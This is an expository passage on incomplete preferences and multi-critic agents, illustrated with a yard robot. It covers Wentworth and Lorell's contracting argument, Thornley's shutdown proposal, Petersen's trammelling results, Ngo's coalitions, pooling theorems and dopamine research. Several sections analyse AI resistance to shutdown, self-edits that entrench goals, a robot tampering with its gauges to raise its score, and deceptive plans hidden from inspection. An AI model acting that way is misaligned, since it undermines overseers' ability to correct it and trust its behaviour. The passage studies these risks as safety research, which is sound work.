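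A committee whose members all have vetoes would behave the same way. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee swaps only if neither objects. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each member has a utility function, and the committee prefers B to A if B is better for all of them. The yard robot is such a committee if its critics hold vetoes. The feeder is worth 6 for food and 1 for water, and the shed is worth 5 for each. The food critic blocks a move from the feeder to the shed, and the water critic blocks a move back, so the robot stays where it is.

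Wentworth's argument covers only choices without uncertainty, but an older theorem covers some choices under uncertainty. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for such choices and shows that a set of expected utilities then represents the agent's preferences. Roughly, the agent prefers one prospect to another if its expected utility is higher under every utility function in the set. The utilities can depend on the state of the world, so water may be worth more on a hot day.

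### A contract that removes vetoes

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that parties with vetoes can all gain by agreeing in advance not to use some of them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it for another. Three of the toppings have these utilities.

| Topping | John | David |
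|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to allow some of these swaps. Over many evenings, this might turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. John loses 10 on the first group and gains 20 on the second, while David gains 20 and loses 10. They eat as much anchovy as before, but ten mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, which both prefer.

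To balance the two kinds of swap, John and David draw random numbers when they sign the contract to decide which vetoes each gives up. If both give up their vetoes, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps. Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't rank a third option, C, against either. Preferences without such a gap already fit a utility function, so an agent that can make contracts with itself should end up maximizing one. They present this as an intuitive argument and leave a rigorous version to others.

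We can construct a similar case in the yard. Each day the robot receives one of two offers. Offer X changes the food critic's value by +3 and the water critic's by −1, and offer Y changes them by −1 and +3. If the offers are equally likely, the average daily results are:

| Rule | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Either critic can veto | 0 | 0 |
| A random critic decides each day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The robot accepts both offers | 1 | 1 |

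With vetoes, the robot refuses everything. Both critics would do better if they agreed in advance to accept both offers.

Now suppose X comes on 90% of days. Accepting everything would cost the water critic 0.6 a day. But the robot could always accept Y and accept X only with probability $p$, which gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Food:}\quad & 0.9 \times 3p - 0.1 \\
\text{Water:}\quad & 0.1 \times 3 - 0.9p
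\end{aligned}
$$

Both are positive if $p$ is between 1/27 and 1/3. If the robot accepts X one time in five, food gains 0.44 a day and water gains 0.12.

This policy also maximizes a weighted sum with weights of 1 for food and 3 for water. Offer Y is then worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the robot always takes it. Offer X is worth 3 − 3 = 0, so the sum is the same however often the robot takes it. The critics therefore still have to bargain over $p$, which determines how they share the gain. Food gets almost all of it near $p = 1/3$, and water does near $p = 1/27$.

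A deal works only if the offers let both critics gain. If Y never came, the water critic would gain nothing by letting X through. And if each offer raised one critic's value by 1 and lowered the other's by 3, accepting both equally often would lower both values. A robot that weighted food and water equally would refuse these offers too, so the vetoes would block nothing that it would accept.

### Planning ahead without a contract

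The argument threatened a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for AI systems that let people shut them down. Thornley wants an agent to lack any preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that it has no reason to press its off switch or to guard it. The agent would still have preferences between outcomes that last equally long, and these could guide its work. If agents tend to complete their preferences, the agent may come to prefer one shutdown time to another.

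Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a short-sighted veto rule, which judges each swap separately. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead compare whole sequences of swaps. It rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one, and chooses freely among the remaining sequences. If it knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom. It avoids the loss without a contract and may still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

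Wentworth objected that an agent seldom knows which swaps will become available. Thornley answered that the agent can treat uncertain future swaps as a lottery and compare lotteries in the same way. In the yard, a far-sighted robot with incomplete preferences can make its plan before it learns which offer has come. If the offers are equally likely, accepting whichever comes averages +1 for each critic, so the robot rejects the wasteful plan of refusing both. But the rule also permits it to accept X and refuse Y, which averages +1.5 for food and −0.5 for water, so the water critic may end up worse off than it would with vetoes.

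Thornley also argues that the loss gives an agent no reason to complete its preferences. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss without completing them, and an agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice the loss. The contracting argument therefore requires somebody else to look ahead. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this, suggesting that a designer, evolution or a training process could shape a short-sighted agent. Thornley responds that a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can choose to leave its preferences incomplete.

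Completing a short-sighted agent's preferences may not help it much either. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent chooses between A and B. Half the time, choosing B leads to an improved version of A, and the other half, choosing A leads to an improved version of B. However the designer fixes the first choice, half the time the agent misses an improved version of the option it took. If the first case instead has a probability of 60%, always choosing B lowers the rate of missed improvements to 40%, but only an agent that looks ahead can do better.

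*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a planning rule for agents with incomplete preferences and proves that it makes them *invulnerable*, meaning that they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The agent chooses among plans that are acceptable now, excluding any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point. The result holds even under uncertainty, whether agents replan at every step or reason backwards from what they will do later. For agents that replan, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to waste, but they don't show that a learned agent would follow such a rule.

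### Whether the gaps last

An agent that avoids waste might still come to behave as though its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. For agents that know which choices may lie ahead, Petersen gives a conceptual argument instead of a proof. A hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water, so it picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water.

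The proofs cover agents that discover choices they hadn't thought of. If these are only new ways to reach familiar outcomes, no trammelling occurs. If the outcomes are new, trammelling is limited. Petersen sorts the outcomes into groups so that the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same group but no two from different groups. The agent's choice remains arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are groups.

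The limit doesn't apply to the yard robot, because we can't sort its outcomes this way. The robot ranks 5 units of food and 5 of water above both (4, 1) and (1, 4), so all three would have to be in one group. But it can't rank (4, 1) against (1, 4). Another of Petersen's results does apply. When the robot can't rank any of the available options against each other and has met no option better than any of them, its choice stays arbitrary.

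Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule merely moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If it picked a plan in which somebody presses the off switch, it might resist attempts to stop that person. Petersen answered that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, since the agent may choose differently next time. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns whether an agent's permitted plans or its later behaviour matter for safety.

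Thornley concedes that the argument for goal preservation gives an agent no reason to preserve gaps in its preferences. If the agent can't rank A and B, modifying itself to prefer A won't lead to any choice that it now considers worse. The agent has no reason to fill the gap, but it could still do so by accident or for a small reward. Thornley suggested training agents to value keeping their current preferences, but regarded the problem as unsolved.

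Critics with vetoes are better protected against such edits. If the yard robot could edit itself so that it always chose the feeder over the shed, the water critic would block the change, whereas an agent that merely lacks a preference between the two has no part to block it.

### A good gamble with no good outcome

The deal over X and Y is also odd because the robot prefers the gamble to getting nothing, but doesn't prefer either of its possible outcomes to getting nothing. Each critic values the gamble at +1 on average, so both prefer it to nothing. But X lowers the water critic's value by 1 and Y lowers the food critic's value by 1, so neither outcome is better than nothing for both critics.

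Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, studies a principle that rules this out. Under *Negative Dominance*, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Complete preferences that satisfy the usual axioms also satisfy this principle. Lederman proves that with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with several other plausible principles, including independence, one of the four axioms behind expected utility.

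Incomplete preferences therefore have a proven drawback, even for agents that never waste resources. The contracting argument depends on how an agent responds to this conflict. If the robot judges gambles by whether both critics' averages rise, it satisfies independence and has a reason to sign. But it has no reason to sign if it accepts Negative Dominance, because then it doesn't prefer the deal to getting nothing.

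### Who would make the deal

Even if a deal benefits every critic, somebody has to propose it, agree on its terms and enforce it.

Enforcing a deal may be the easiest part when the critics share one robot. When offer X arrives, the water critic would do better to break the deal and veto the offer, but it no longer has a veto if the deal was an edit to the arbiter. It would have to get the edit reversed, and if edits need every critic's consent, the food critic would refuse. Unanimous consent makes a deal hard to undo, even if changed circumstances make it bad for one side. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the parties may therefore need to agree on a policy that responds to new information, rather than on a fixed ranking.

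The critics also have to agree on what will happen. Suppose the food critic predicts that 80% of offers will be Y and the water critic predicts that 80% will be X. Each expects to lose 0.2 a day if the robot accepts everything, and no other acceptance rates suit both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make such deals possible. For example, if the critics could share every gain so that each offer brought +1 to both, their predictions wouldn't matter. But sharing gains this way would require turning food into water, which the robot can't always do.

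Private information can also prevent a deal. When 90% of offers are X, the water critic could claim that it loses 2 from each X when it really loses 1. It would then insist that the robot accept X at most one time in six. If the critics settled on one time in ten, the water critic would gain 0.21 a day instead of 0.12. But if it claimed a loss of 9 or more, no rate would seem to benefit both critics, and the deal would fail. More generally, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy.

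This obstacle matters less if the arbiter can read the critics' estimates directly, since a head trained for accuracy isn't rewarded for exaggerating. But such a head can't bargain either, because it doesn't propose contracts, hold out for better terms, or act to keep its veto. The same is true of a local-greedy critic. Only modules that learn how to gain influence, such as the bidders in an auction, could come to negotiate even roughly as John and David do.

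So for most agents with several critics, the deal would have to come from the designer or from training. A designer who rewards both food and water could train the arbiter to accept both offers without negotiation. But such training optimizes the designer's score, and that may not benefit every critic. If the designer counts only food, the arbiter will learn to accept X every time and never accept Y. Wentworth and Lorell give a plausible account of how training might produce a unified maximizer, but every part is guaranteed to gain only if the process that chooses the edit requires it.

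### The drive in control makes the edit

In many agents with changing needs, no critic holds a veto. Suppose the robot weights food at 3 and water at 1 when it is hungry, and the reverse when it is thirsty. It spends half its time in each condition and normally collects 6 units each of food and water. If it edited itself to keep the hungry weights permanently, it would collect 9 units of food and 1 of water. Keeping the thirsty weights would give it 1 unit of food and 9 of water.

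The result depends on which weights the robot uses to judge the future:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Drive in control:}\quad & \sum_t \gamma^t\, w(s_{\text{now}})^\top r_t \\
\text{One utility function:}\quad & \sum_t \gamma^t\, w(s_t)^\top r_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The first formula applies the robot's present weights to all future food and water. The second applies the weights for the condition it will be in when each reward arrives. For the table, we assume that 5 of the usual 6 units of food arrive while the robot is hungry and 5 of the 6 units of water while it is thirsty. After an edit, food and water each arrive equally often in both conditions. We leave out discounting.

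| Edit | Hunger in control | Thirst in control | One utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| Keep the hungry weights | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| Keep the thirsty weights | 12 | 28 | 20 |

If the drive in control determines which edits are accepted, its priority becomes permanent. The robot's permanent priorities then depend on whether it was hungry or thirsty when it gained the ability to edit itself. A robot with one utility function refuses both edits whether it is hungry or thirsty, although its weights change just as often. Changing weights therefore don't show that an agent is a coalition.

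The second robot has a different weakness. If it could edit its gauges to show that it is always hungry and thirsty, every unit would count for 3, and its score would rise from 32 to 36 if it still collected 6 units of each. A designer could prevent this by making hunger and thirst themselves lower the score, or by basing the weights on the state of the robot's body instead of its gauges.

Wentworth describes preferences that change by adding hidden states. Somebody might prefer New York to Boston if they came from Washington, and Boston to New York if they came from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly between them, so they need no preference between them. Similarly, a market can't have a preference between two distributions of wealth, because its traders never decide to redistribute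 their wealth. Self-modification removes this restriction, because a robot that can rewrite its hunger can move from one hidden state to another, so it needs some way to compare them.

The drives could both benefit from a ban on entrenchment if they agreed to it before knowing which will get the first chance to edit. Without it, each has an even chance of getting 28 or 12, an average of 20, while the ban guarantees 24. Once hunger is in control, it can get 28 by editing, so it has no reason to agree. A designer could impose the ban from the start by letting the drives take turns over ordinary actions but requiring both to approve edits.

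### Binding an impatient future self

The robot with two discount factors plans to wait for a larger meal but then takes the smaller one. If it can foresee this reversal while both meals are still far off, it has a different reason to edit itself, which is to prevent its later self from changing the plan. It could delete the impatient critic or adopt the weights Pitis proposed, which depend on past discounting.

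The argument for goal preservation doesn't rule out this edit, because it assumes that the unedited robot would carry out the policy that is best by its current values, and this robot wouldn't. Hibbard's theorem excludes the case by assuming a constant discount factor. The agent in Pitis's example, which always plans to start working tomorrow, could raise its total from 1 to 3.2 by binding itself. It would do so only if it predicted its own behaviour realistically, since it would see no point in binding itself if it expected to follow its plan anyway.

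Binding has the higher combined value, but the separate objectives conflict. Playing forever is worth 1 to the play objective, and playing once and then working forever is worth 0.5. If both objectives had vetoes, the play objective's veto would block the edit. No other plan is worth more than 1 to the play objective, so no trade could compensate it for the edit, and the contracting argument doesn't apply. The edit reduces the play objective's influence, even though it looks like better self-control for the agent as a whole.

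Once the smaller meal is within reach, the robot would rather undo its commitment. A designer could make every edit take effect only after a delay, such as ten steps. The patient critic dominates at that distance, so the robot would keep its plan. But a delay always favours the critic with the longest horizon.

### Whether a coalition can last

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks coalitions may last, although they should be temporary if every group of parts can gain by merging into one maximizer. His *Coalitional agency* (2024) treats an agent's goals as parts that know about their situation, bargain over how the agent's goals develop, and can make binding agreements. Some parts could then keep influence they secured early, even after others became much more capable, much as childhood goals still influence an adult.

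Ngo calls the idea speculative and raises objections to each assumption. A broad worldview might act like a part that knows about its situation, but smaller parts are less likely to. Training may change an agent's goals without consent, unless the agent can influence its training data, how it explores, or the people in charge. Because nobody outside the agent enforces agreements, a later version may want to break burdensome promises made by an earlier, less capable one. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its predecessors' promises can't expect its successors to keep the promises it makes.

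In 2025 Ngo developed the case against merging. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their values gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight, or is indifferent to how the cake is divided if the weights are equal. Neither outcome protects both people's interests. Each also has a reason to lie about their preferences when they negotiate the weights, and the loser has a reason to abandon the deal later. Ngo therefore expects parts to agree instead on a decision procedure that gives them a reason to be honest, such as voting, taking turns or dividing responsibilities. He suggests prediction markets for combining beliefs, auctions for choosing plans and votes for combining values.

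Opponents of the proposal reply that if a procedure leaves gains unclaimed, everyone has a reason to renegotiate. In the yard example, letting a random critic decide each day earns each critic 0.5, while accepting both offers earns each 1. The best deals, which nobody can improve for one side without hurting the other, are the ones a maximizer of some weighted sum would choose, perhaps after a coin toss. The cake example also depends on a second slice being worth as much as the first. In Critch's version, where half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, a maximizer with equal weights shares the cake.

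Ngo accepts these points for ideal bargaining but doubts that real bargaining is close to ideal. Suppose the critics have merged with equal weights, and then the world changes so that only X ever comes. The robot accepts it every day, so each day food gains 3 and water loses 1. If a random critic still decided each day, water would lose only 0.5 on average, and if water had a veto, it would lose nothing. If the critics can't foresee such changes, a less efficient procedure may be worth using. The predictions that coalitions will collapse and that they will last are both conjectures about future agents, and neither side has tested them.

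### When pooling benefits every part

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove results about when parts gain by combining. They describe each part $i$ as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, which represents both what the part predicts and what it favours. The part's utility for an outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$, which they chose because language models are trained to give high log-probability to text.

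A *linear pool* averages the parts' probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* multiplies them, with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A part benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] > \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

In a constructed example, the food part and the water part have equal weights. Both favour the shed, and each almost rules out the other's second choice.

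| | Shed | Feeder | Tap | Food part's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food part alone | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | −0.62 |
| Water part alone | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.299 | |
| Linear pool | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −1.47 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 | −0.53 |

The logarithmic pool makes the shed much more likely, and by symmetry the water part gains as much as the food part. The linear pool often sends the robot to a place that one part has almost ruled out. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never benefit some parts without harming others. The same is true of a logarithmic pool if there are only two outcomes, because the pooled probabilities lie between those of the two parts, so at least one part's favourite outcome becomes less likely. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every part.

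They also prove several limits:

- Some sets of parts are incompatible, and no positive weights make all of them better off.
- If a part gains from a pool and we divide it into smaller parts, one of the smaller parts can still lose.
- If an agent can be divided into parts that all gain from the pool, so can any agent whose probabilities are close enough to its own.

The last result describes a kind of stability, but it doesn't show that the parts would resist an edit. The logarithmic pool corresponds to a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, $\sum_i \beta_i \log P_i(o)$, which the agent turns back into probabilities. So the agent behaves like the soft maximizers in the section on later actions, with one combined utility function and some randomness. The theorems show when parts benefit from pooling, but not that a coalition would survive in preference to a maximizer.

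By this measure of benefit, the food part would score −0.36 if the robot always went to the shed, which is higher than its score under either the pool or its own distribution. A part can therefore gain just because the pool is less random than the part's own distribution, without getting anything in exchange for a concession.

Another theorem concerns increasing the weight of one part while keeping the agent's overall behaviour almost the same. If the parts that broadly agree with the favoured one don't lose weight, a part that opposes it must gain weight. In the yard, if a designer gives the food part more weight but keeps the robot's behaviour much as before, the water part might also need more weight, taken from a part with no preference between places.

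Lee and colleagues use this to model the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make a hostile character easier to bring out. (Waluigi is Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games.) They also prove that, for the same small change in overall behaviour, bringing out the hostile part and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful part alone. Both results rely on approximations for small changes.

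The parts in these theorems need not correspond to anything researchers could find inside a trained network. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their model can be divided into as many different parts as we like that together reproduce its behaviour exactly. A successful division therefore isn't evidence that the agent has separate parts that could bargain, veto an edit or take control.

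## Many drives and one learned valuation in brains and brain-like AI

Animals face the same problem as the yard robot. A rat needs food, water and salt, and its need for each changes from hour to hour, but it can walk in only one direction at a time. Neuroscientists disagree about whether its brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward or a single value for all of them, and about where separate values would be combined. Similar questions arise in proposals for AI systems modelled on the brain.

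### The dopamine signal

The standard theory of reward learning in the brain rests on a 1997 paper about monkeys that learned to expect a bit of apple or juice after a flash of light. At first, midbrain neurons that release dopamine fired more when the reward arrived. After training, they fired at the light instead, and their firing dipped if no reward followed. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how this pattern matched the temporal-difference error, the same quantity that trains the robot's critics. In this theory, dopamine neurons send one error signal to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that learns how much reward to expect.

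More complicated experiments have since found dopamine signals that vary across neurons and brain regions. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on signals that depend on the type of reward. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) adds signals related to threats and habits. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports what happens to dopamine release when a food loses its appeal.

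| Animal | Task | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Finding its way through a virtual maze | Some neurons responded to visual cues, others to movement or other parts of the task | The Transmitter |
| Monkey | Seeing pictures that predicted juice or banana | 7 of 19 neurons responded differently to the two types of reward | Millidge and colleagues |
| Rat | Meeting a food cue after eating its fill | Dopamine release fell without any new training | Robke and colleagues |
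| Mouse | Exploring a new object | Dopamine rose in the tail of the striatum as the mouse retreated, but not as it approached | Mahajan and Seymour |
| Songbird | Singing | Dopamine followed errors in the song, but switched to a female's call when she responded | The Transmitter |
| Fruit fly | Learning from sugar, water, courtship or punishment | Different neurons responded to each | Millidge and colleagues |

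In mammals, different types of dopamine neuron often connect to different parts of the striatum. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* compares this arrangement to the separate compartments of the fruit fly's memory centre.

### Separate rewards or separate clues

Varied error signals don't prove that a brain has varied goals. In 2024 Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues proposed a model in which the brain learns only one value, but each dopamine neuron receives only some of the information behind it. If the value is a weighted sum of features $\phi_i$ of the animal's situation, the error in channel $i$ is

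$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + w_i\,(\gamma\,\phi_i' - \phi_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of channels and $\phi_i'$ is the feature at the next step. Added together, the channels give the ordinary error for the total reward. In a made-up example with no discounting, a robot expects 2 units of food because a light is on and 3 more because a machine is humming. If the light goes out, its channel reports −2 and the hum's channel reports 0. The two signals differ, but both concern the same food.

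The team tested this on the mice in the virtual maze. Towers appeared on both sides of a corridor, and a mouse earned water by turning towards the side with more of them. Many neurons responded mainly to towers on one side. They fired more strongly when that side was already ahead and another tower therefore made a correct choice more likely, so they weren't merely detecting towers. Nearly all the neurons responded to the water, as expected if every channel receives the same reward.

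Other recordings support the model less clearly. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found dopamine signals for visual features in one part of the striatum, but notes that they might come from a visual area in the midbrain rather than by the route the model assumes. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* found prediction errors tied to particular features, but in the frontal cortex and striatum of monkeys rather than in dopamine neurons. Joshua Dudman, who favours a different theory of dopamine, told The Transmitter that the model from Daw and Witten's team fits the data only qualitatively.

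Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain does learn separate values. In their Reward Bases model, each type of reward has its own error signal and value. The brain adds these values as the yard robot does, weighting each by the animal's current needs.

The evidence from dopamine neurons comes from a single monkey. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings in which it saw one of five pictures, each predicting a certain amount of juice or banana. A large piece of banana was its second-favourite reward, yet one neuron that responded to juice fired below its resting rate when the banana picture appeared. Across the 19 neurons, responses to the best juice and the best banana were not positively correlated, although a single shared error would have made them so. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, but the team showed in a simulation that a network can still learn the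 correct separate values from such mixtures.

These recordings don't clearly decide between the two models, because both allow neurons to respond differently to different pictures. A better test would compare responses to unexpected food and unexpected drink. Daw and Witten's model predicts that the same neurons will respond to both, while Reward Bases predicts that some will respond more to one. Millidge and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which food and water delivered straight to the stomach raised activity in separate groups of dopamine neurons.

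### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The strongest behavioural evidence for weights that change with need comes from an experiment on rats. Each rat learned that one lever came with sweet juice and another with very salty water, which it disliked. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats approached the salt lever at once, before tasting salt in their new state.

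An ordinary critic could not produce this change. If it had learned that the salt lever was worth −10, its estimate would stay at −10 until the rat tasted the salt again and found it rewarding. In Reward Bases, the separate salt value predicts an amount of salt, say 10 units, and the weight determines whether that salt is good or bad. When the weight changes from −1 to 2, the lever's value changes from −10 to 20 without further learning.

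A rat that can imagine the consequences of approaching a lever could adjust to its needs without separate values. Millidge and colleagues accept that brains also plan this way, but argue that planning is unlikely to be the whole explanation because animals with very simple brains adjust to their needs too. Robke and colleagues measured a drop in dopamine in well-fed rats, whether the rats had filled up on the same food or were full in general. This drop is compatible with both planning and separate values.

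The simplest version of Reward Bases learns equally well about every reward at all times, which real animals don't. Fish that first encounter a stimulus while hungry later choose it more often than fish that first encounter it when full. To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues multiply each error by the animal's current need. But then an animal learns nothing about a reward whose weight is zero, so it can't revalue that reward when the need arises. (The rats could still learn about salt in this version because they disliked it, which gave it a negative weight.)

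Reward Bases also shares the weakness of shared-policy critics, whose values may be wrong once new needs call for different behaviour.

### The two-juice task

Mahajan and Seymour's preprint is about this problem. In their example, an agent chooses between two kinds of juice that are equally valuable per millilitre. The agent goes left or right and then makes a second choice. Going left leads to the most of juice 1, and going right leads to the most of juice 2. The amounts below are invented to reproduce the values in the preprint, where each juice has a weight of one half.

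| First choice | Possible amounts (juice 1, juice 2) | True value | Sum of local-greedy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (7, 0) or (0, 3) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Right | (1, 0) or (0, 9) | 4.5 | 5 |

On the left, one local-greedy critic expects 7 and the other expects 3, so their weighted sum is 5, although the agent can't get both. The same mistake on the right also gives 5, and the agent chooses between the two sides at random. (Mahajan and Seymour attribute this method to Russell and Zimdars, who had in fact recommended shared-policy learning to avoid the error.)

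Shared-policy critics have a different weakness. In a simulation where the agent's priorities kept switching between the juices, the critics' estimate for juice 1 became less accurate while the agent pursued juice 2, so the agent was slow to switch back.

Mahajan and Seymour's remedy is to penalize the agent for departing from a default policy, as in the soft values that combine exactly. The combined value is

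$$Q_c(s,a) = \tau \log \sum_i w_i\,e^{\,Q_i(s,a)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\tau = 1$ and a default of choosing at random, the amounts in the table give about 5.6 for left and 7.6 for right, so the agent prefers the better side. Each critic also learns the best soft policy for its own juice whatever the agent is doing, so a change of priorities doesn't spoil its estimates.

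In a larger simulation, an agent in a four-room grid pursued one of three goals, and the priority goal changed every 1,000 episodes. The soft agent earned the most reward. An agent that used the successor representation, a relative of successor features, sometimes took orders of magnitude more steps to return to an old goal.

These soft values are exact for a different goal than the weighted sum, as in the example where the yard robot passed up the shed. Mahajan and Seymour report that their rule can fit human choices poorly when people are explicitly trying to maximize a weighted sum. They also tried adding the soft values, which was not exact but worked better than adding local-greedy values.

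### Threats and habits in the striatum

The neural data come from the tail of the striatum, where some researchers have found dopamine signals for threats and others for unexpected actions. Mahajan and Seymour argue that one framework can explain both findings.

One model of the mice that approached and retreated from a new object uses a simulated agent with two value functions. One starts neutral, and the other starts negative near the object. The agent gives more weight to the negative one as its belief that it is in danger strengthens. It approaches while that belief is weak, collects signs of danger near the object, and retreats while the belief is strong. The simulated threat signal therefore rises during the retreat, as dopamine does in mice. With only the negative value function, the signal also rises during the approach.

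This result supports the idea of combining several values, but it doesn't support the penalty for leaving a default policy. Mahajan and Seymour say that ordinary temporal-difference learning and plain addition would produce the same pattern. Their model also predicts that two types of neuron in the tail have opposite effects on avoidance, and another group's experiment supports this prediction. The evidence on how the two types change with experience is mixed.

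The penalty does matter in their account of habits. If the default policy slowly copies what the agent usually does, the penalty measures how far the current policy departs from habit. Suppose the agent now goes left 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.37 if its habit is to go left half the time, but only 0.04 once its habit is to go left 80% of the time. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also declined over trials as mice learned a two-choice task. In simulations where actions temporarily stopped affecting rewards, the agent with a habit kept more of its old policy and earned more overall than an ordinary Q-learning agent.

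Mahajan and Seymour's simulations reproduce the shape of earlier recordings, but they made no new recordings to test their model. They acknowledge that separate groups of neurons might carry the threat and movement signals, in which case the tail's dopamine need not be one combined signal. They also say it would count against their model if an animal in a two-step task with rapidly changing priorities unlearned the value of one reward while pursuing another. That would suggest that the animal's critics follow its actual behaviour, as shared-policy critics do.

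### Where the values meet

Every model so far requires a single number, or something equivalent, by the time the animal acts. The models differ in how much remains separate before then. In Reward Bases, the total output of the striatum is the weighted sum of the separate values. In Daw and Witten's model, there is only one value, spread across many neurons.

Wolfram Schultz, who helped develop the original theory, still defends the simpler account. His 2024 paper, *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes dopamine neurons as coding errors in one subjective value. The monkey data partly support him, because all 19 neurons responded more to rewards the monkey preferred, though some also distinguished juice from banana. Gershman, Assad and colleagues think the original theory is probably too simple but defend the idea of prediction errors (*Explaining dopamine through prediction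 errors and beyond*, 2024). Other researchers reject even that idea and argue that dopamine signals novelty, sets the rate of learning or prompts the brain to look back for causes. If they are right, varied dopamine signals may be weak evidence of how many critics a brain has.

### Separate predictions with one total

Steven Byrnes proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2021. The system predicts each reward component separately and sums the predictions to compare possible thoughts or actions, like the yard robot that adds its critics' values. The policy, which determines what the system considers, still learns from a single total error.

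To see what the separate predictions are for, suppose an AI assistant has learned to value both its users' approval and completing its assigned task.

| Thought | Approval | Task | Total | Total without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a joke | 5 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Finish the report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

One claimed benefit of separate columns is that people can inspect them. The total shows only that the assistant prefers telling a joke, while the columns show that it expects approval. Byrnes hoped this would help people tell whether an AI was following yesterday's command or last week's. But the columns don't show how the system plans to get a reward, and a plan to deceive the user could have the same approval value as a plan to help. Byrnes says this kind of inspection would be only partly useful.

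The other benefit is that changes to the weights take effect immediately. If the designer sets the weight on approval to zero, the assistant finishes the report instead. An ordinary critic would adjust only gradually. Byrnes compares this gradual adjustment to that of a person who suddenly stops enjoying admiration. They might soon stop telling jokes but keep watching football for months, a habit they took up to fit in with friends.

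The policy would still lag behind, so jokes would keep occurring to the assistant, and it might tell some out of habit without evaluating them. Byrnes thinks this is acceptable for safety because the most dangerous behaviour would involve new and clever plans, which the system would have to evaluate before acting. This is a guess about future systems. A harmful habit could escape evaluation, and so could a plan whose steps are all habitual. The remaining values may also be out of date, as the yard robot's were when it ignored the courtyard after its priorities changed.

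Byrnes estimated that the extra predictions would increase the computation required by only a few per cent. He had found no earlier test of the idea, but readers pointed him to Horde and successor features. One reader objected that a system that plans with a model of the world can adapt immediately without separate values. Byrnes replied that "model-based" covers many algorithms.

His later writing keeps the basic idea but makes it less like a simple sum. Within months he came to think that the human brain does roughly what he had proposed. In a 2022 series on brain-like AI, he described many learned predictors, some for bodily responses such as salivation. These predictors feed into innate circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which judge a thought as a whole. He has since called the resulting single number "valence".

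### Shards of value

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's 2022 shard theory gives learned values a more active role. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which past rewards strengthened it. A baby that enjoys juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when it sees some. As the child learns to predict the world, the same shard can favour a plan to fetch juice from another room. Several shards may be active at once, and their relative strength determines which plan the agent follows. In more sophisticated agents, shards might bargain like the subagents in the previous section.

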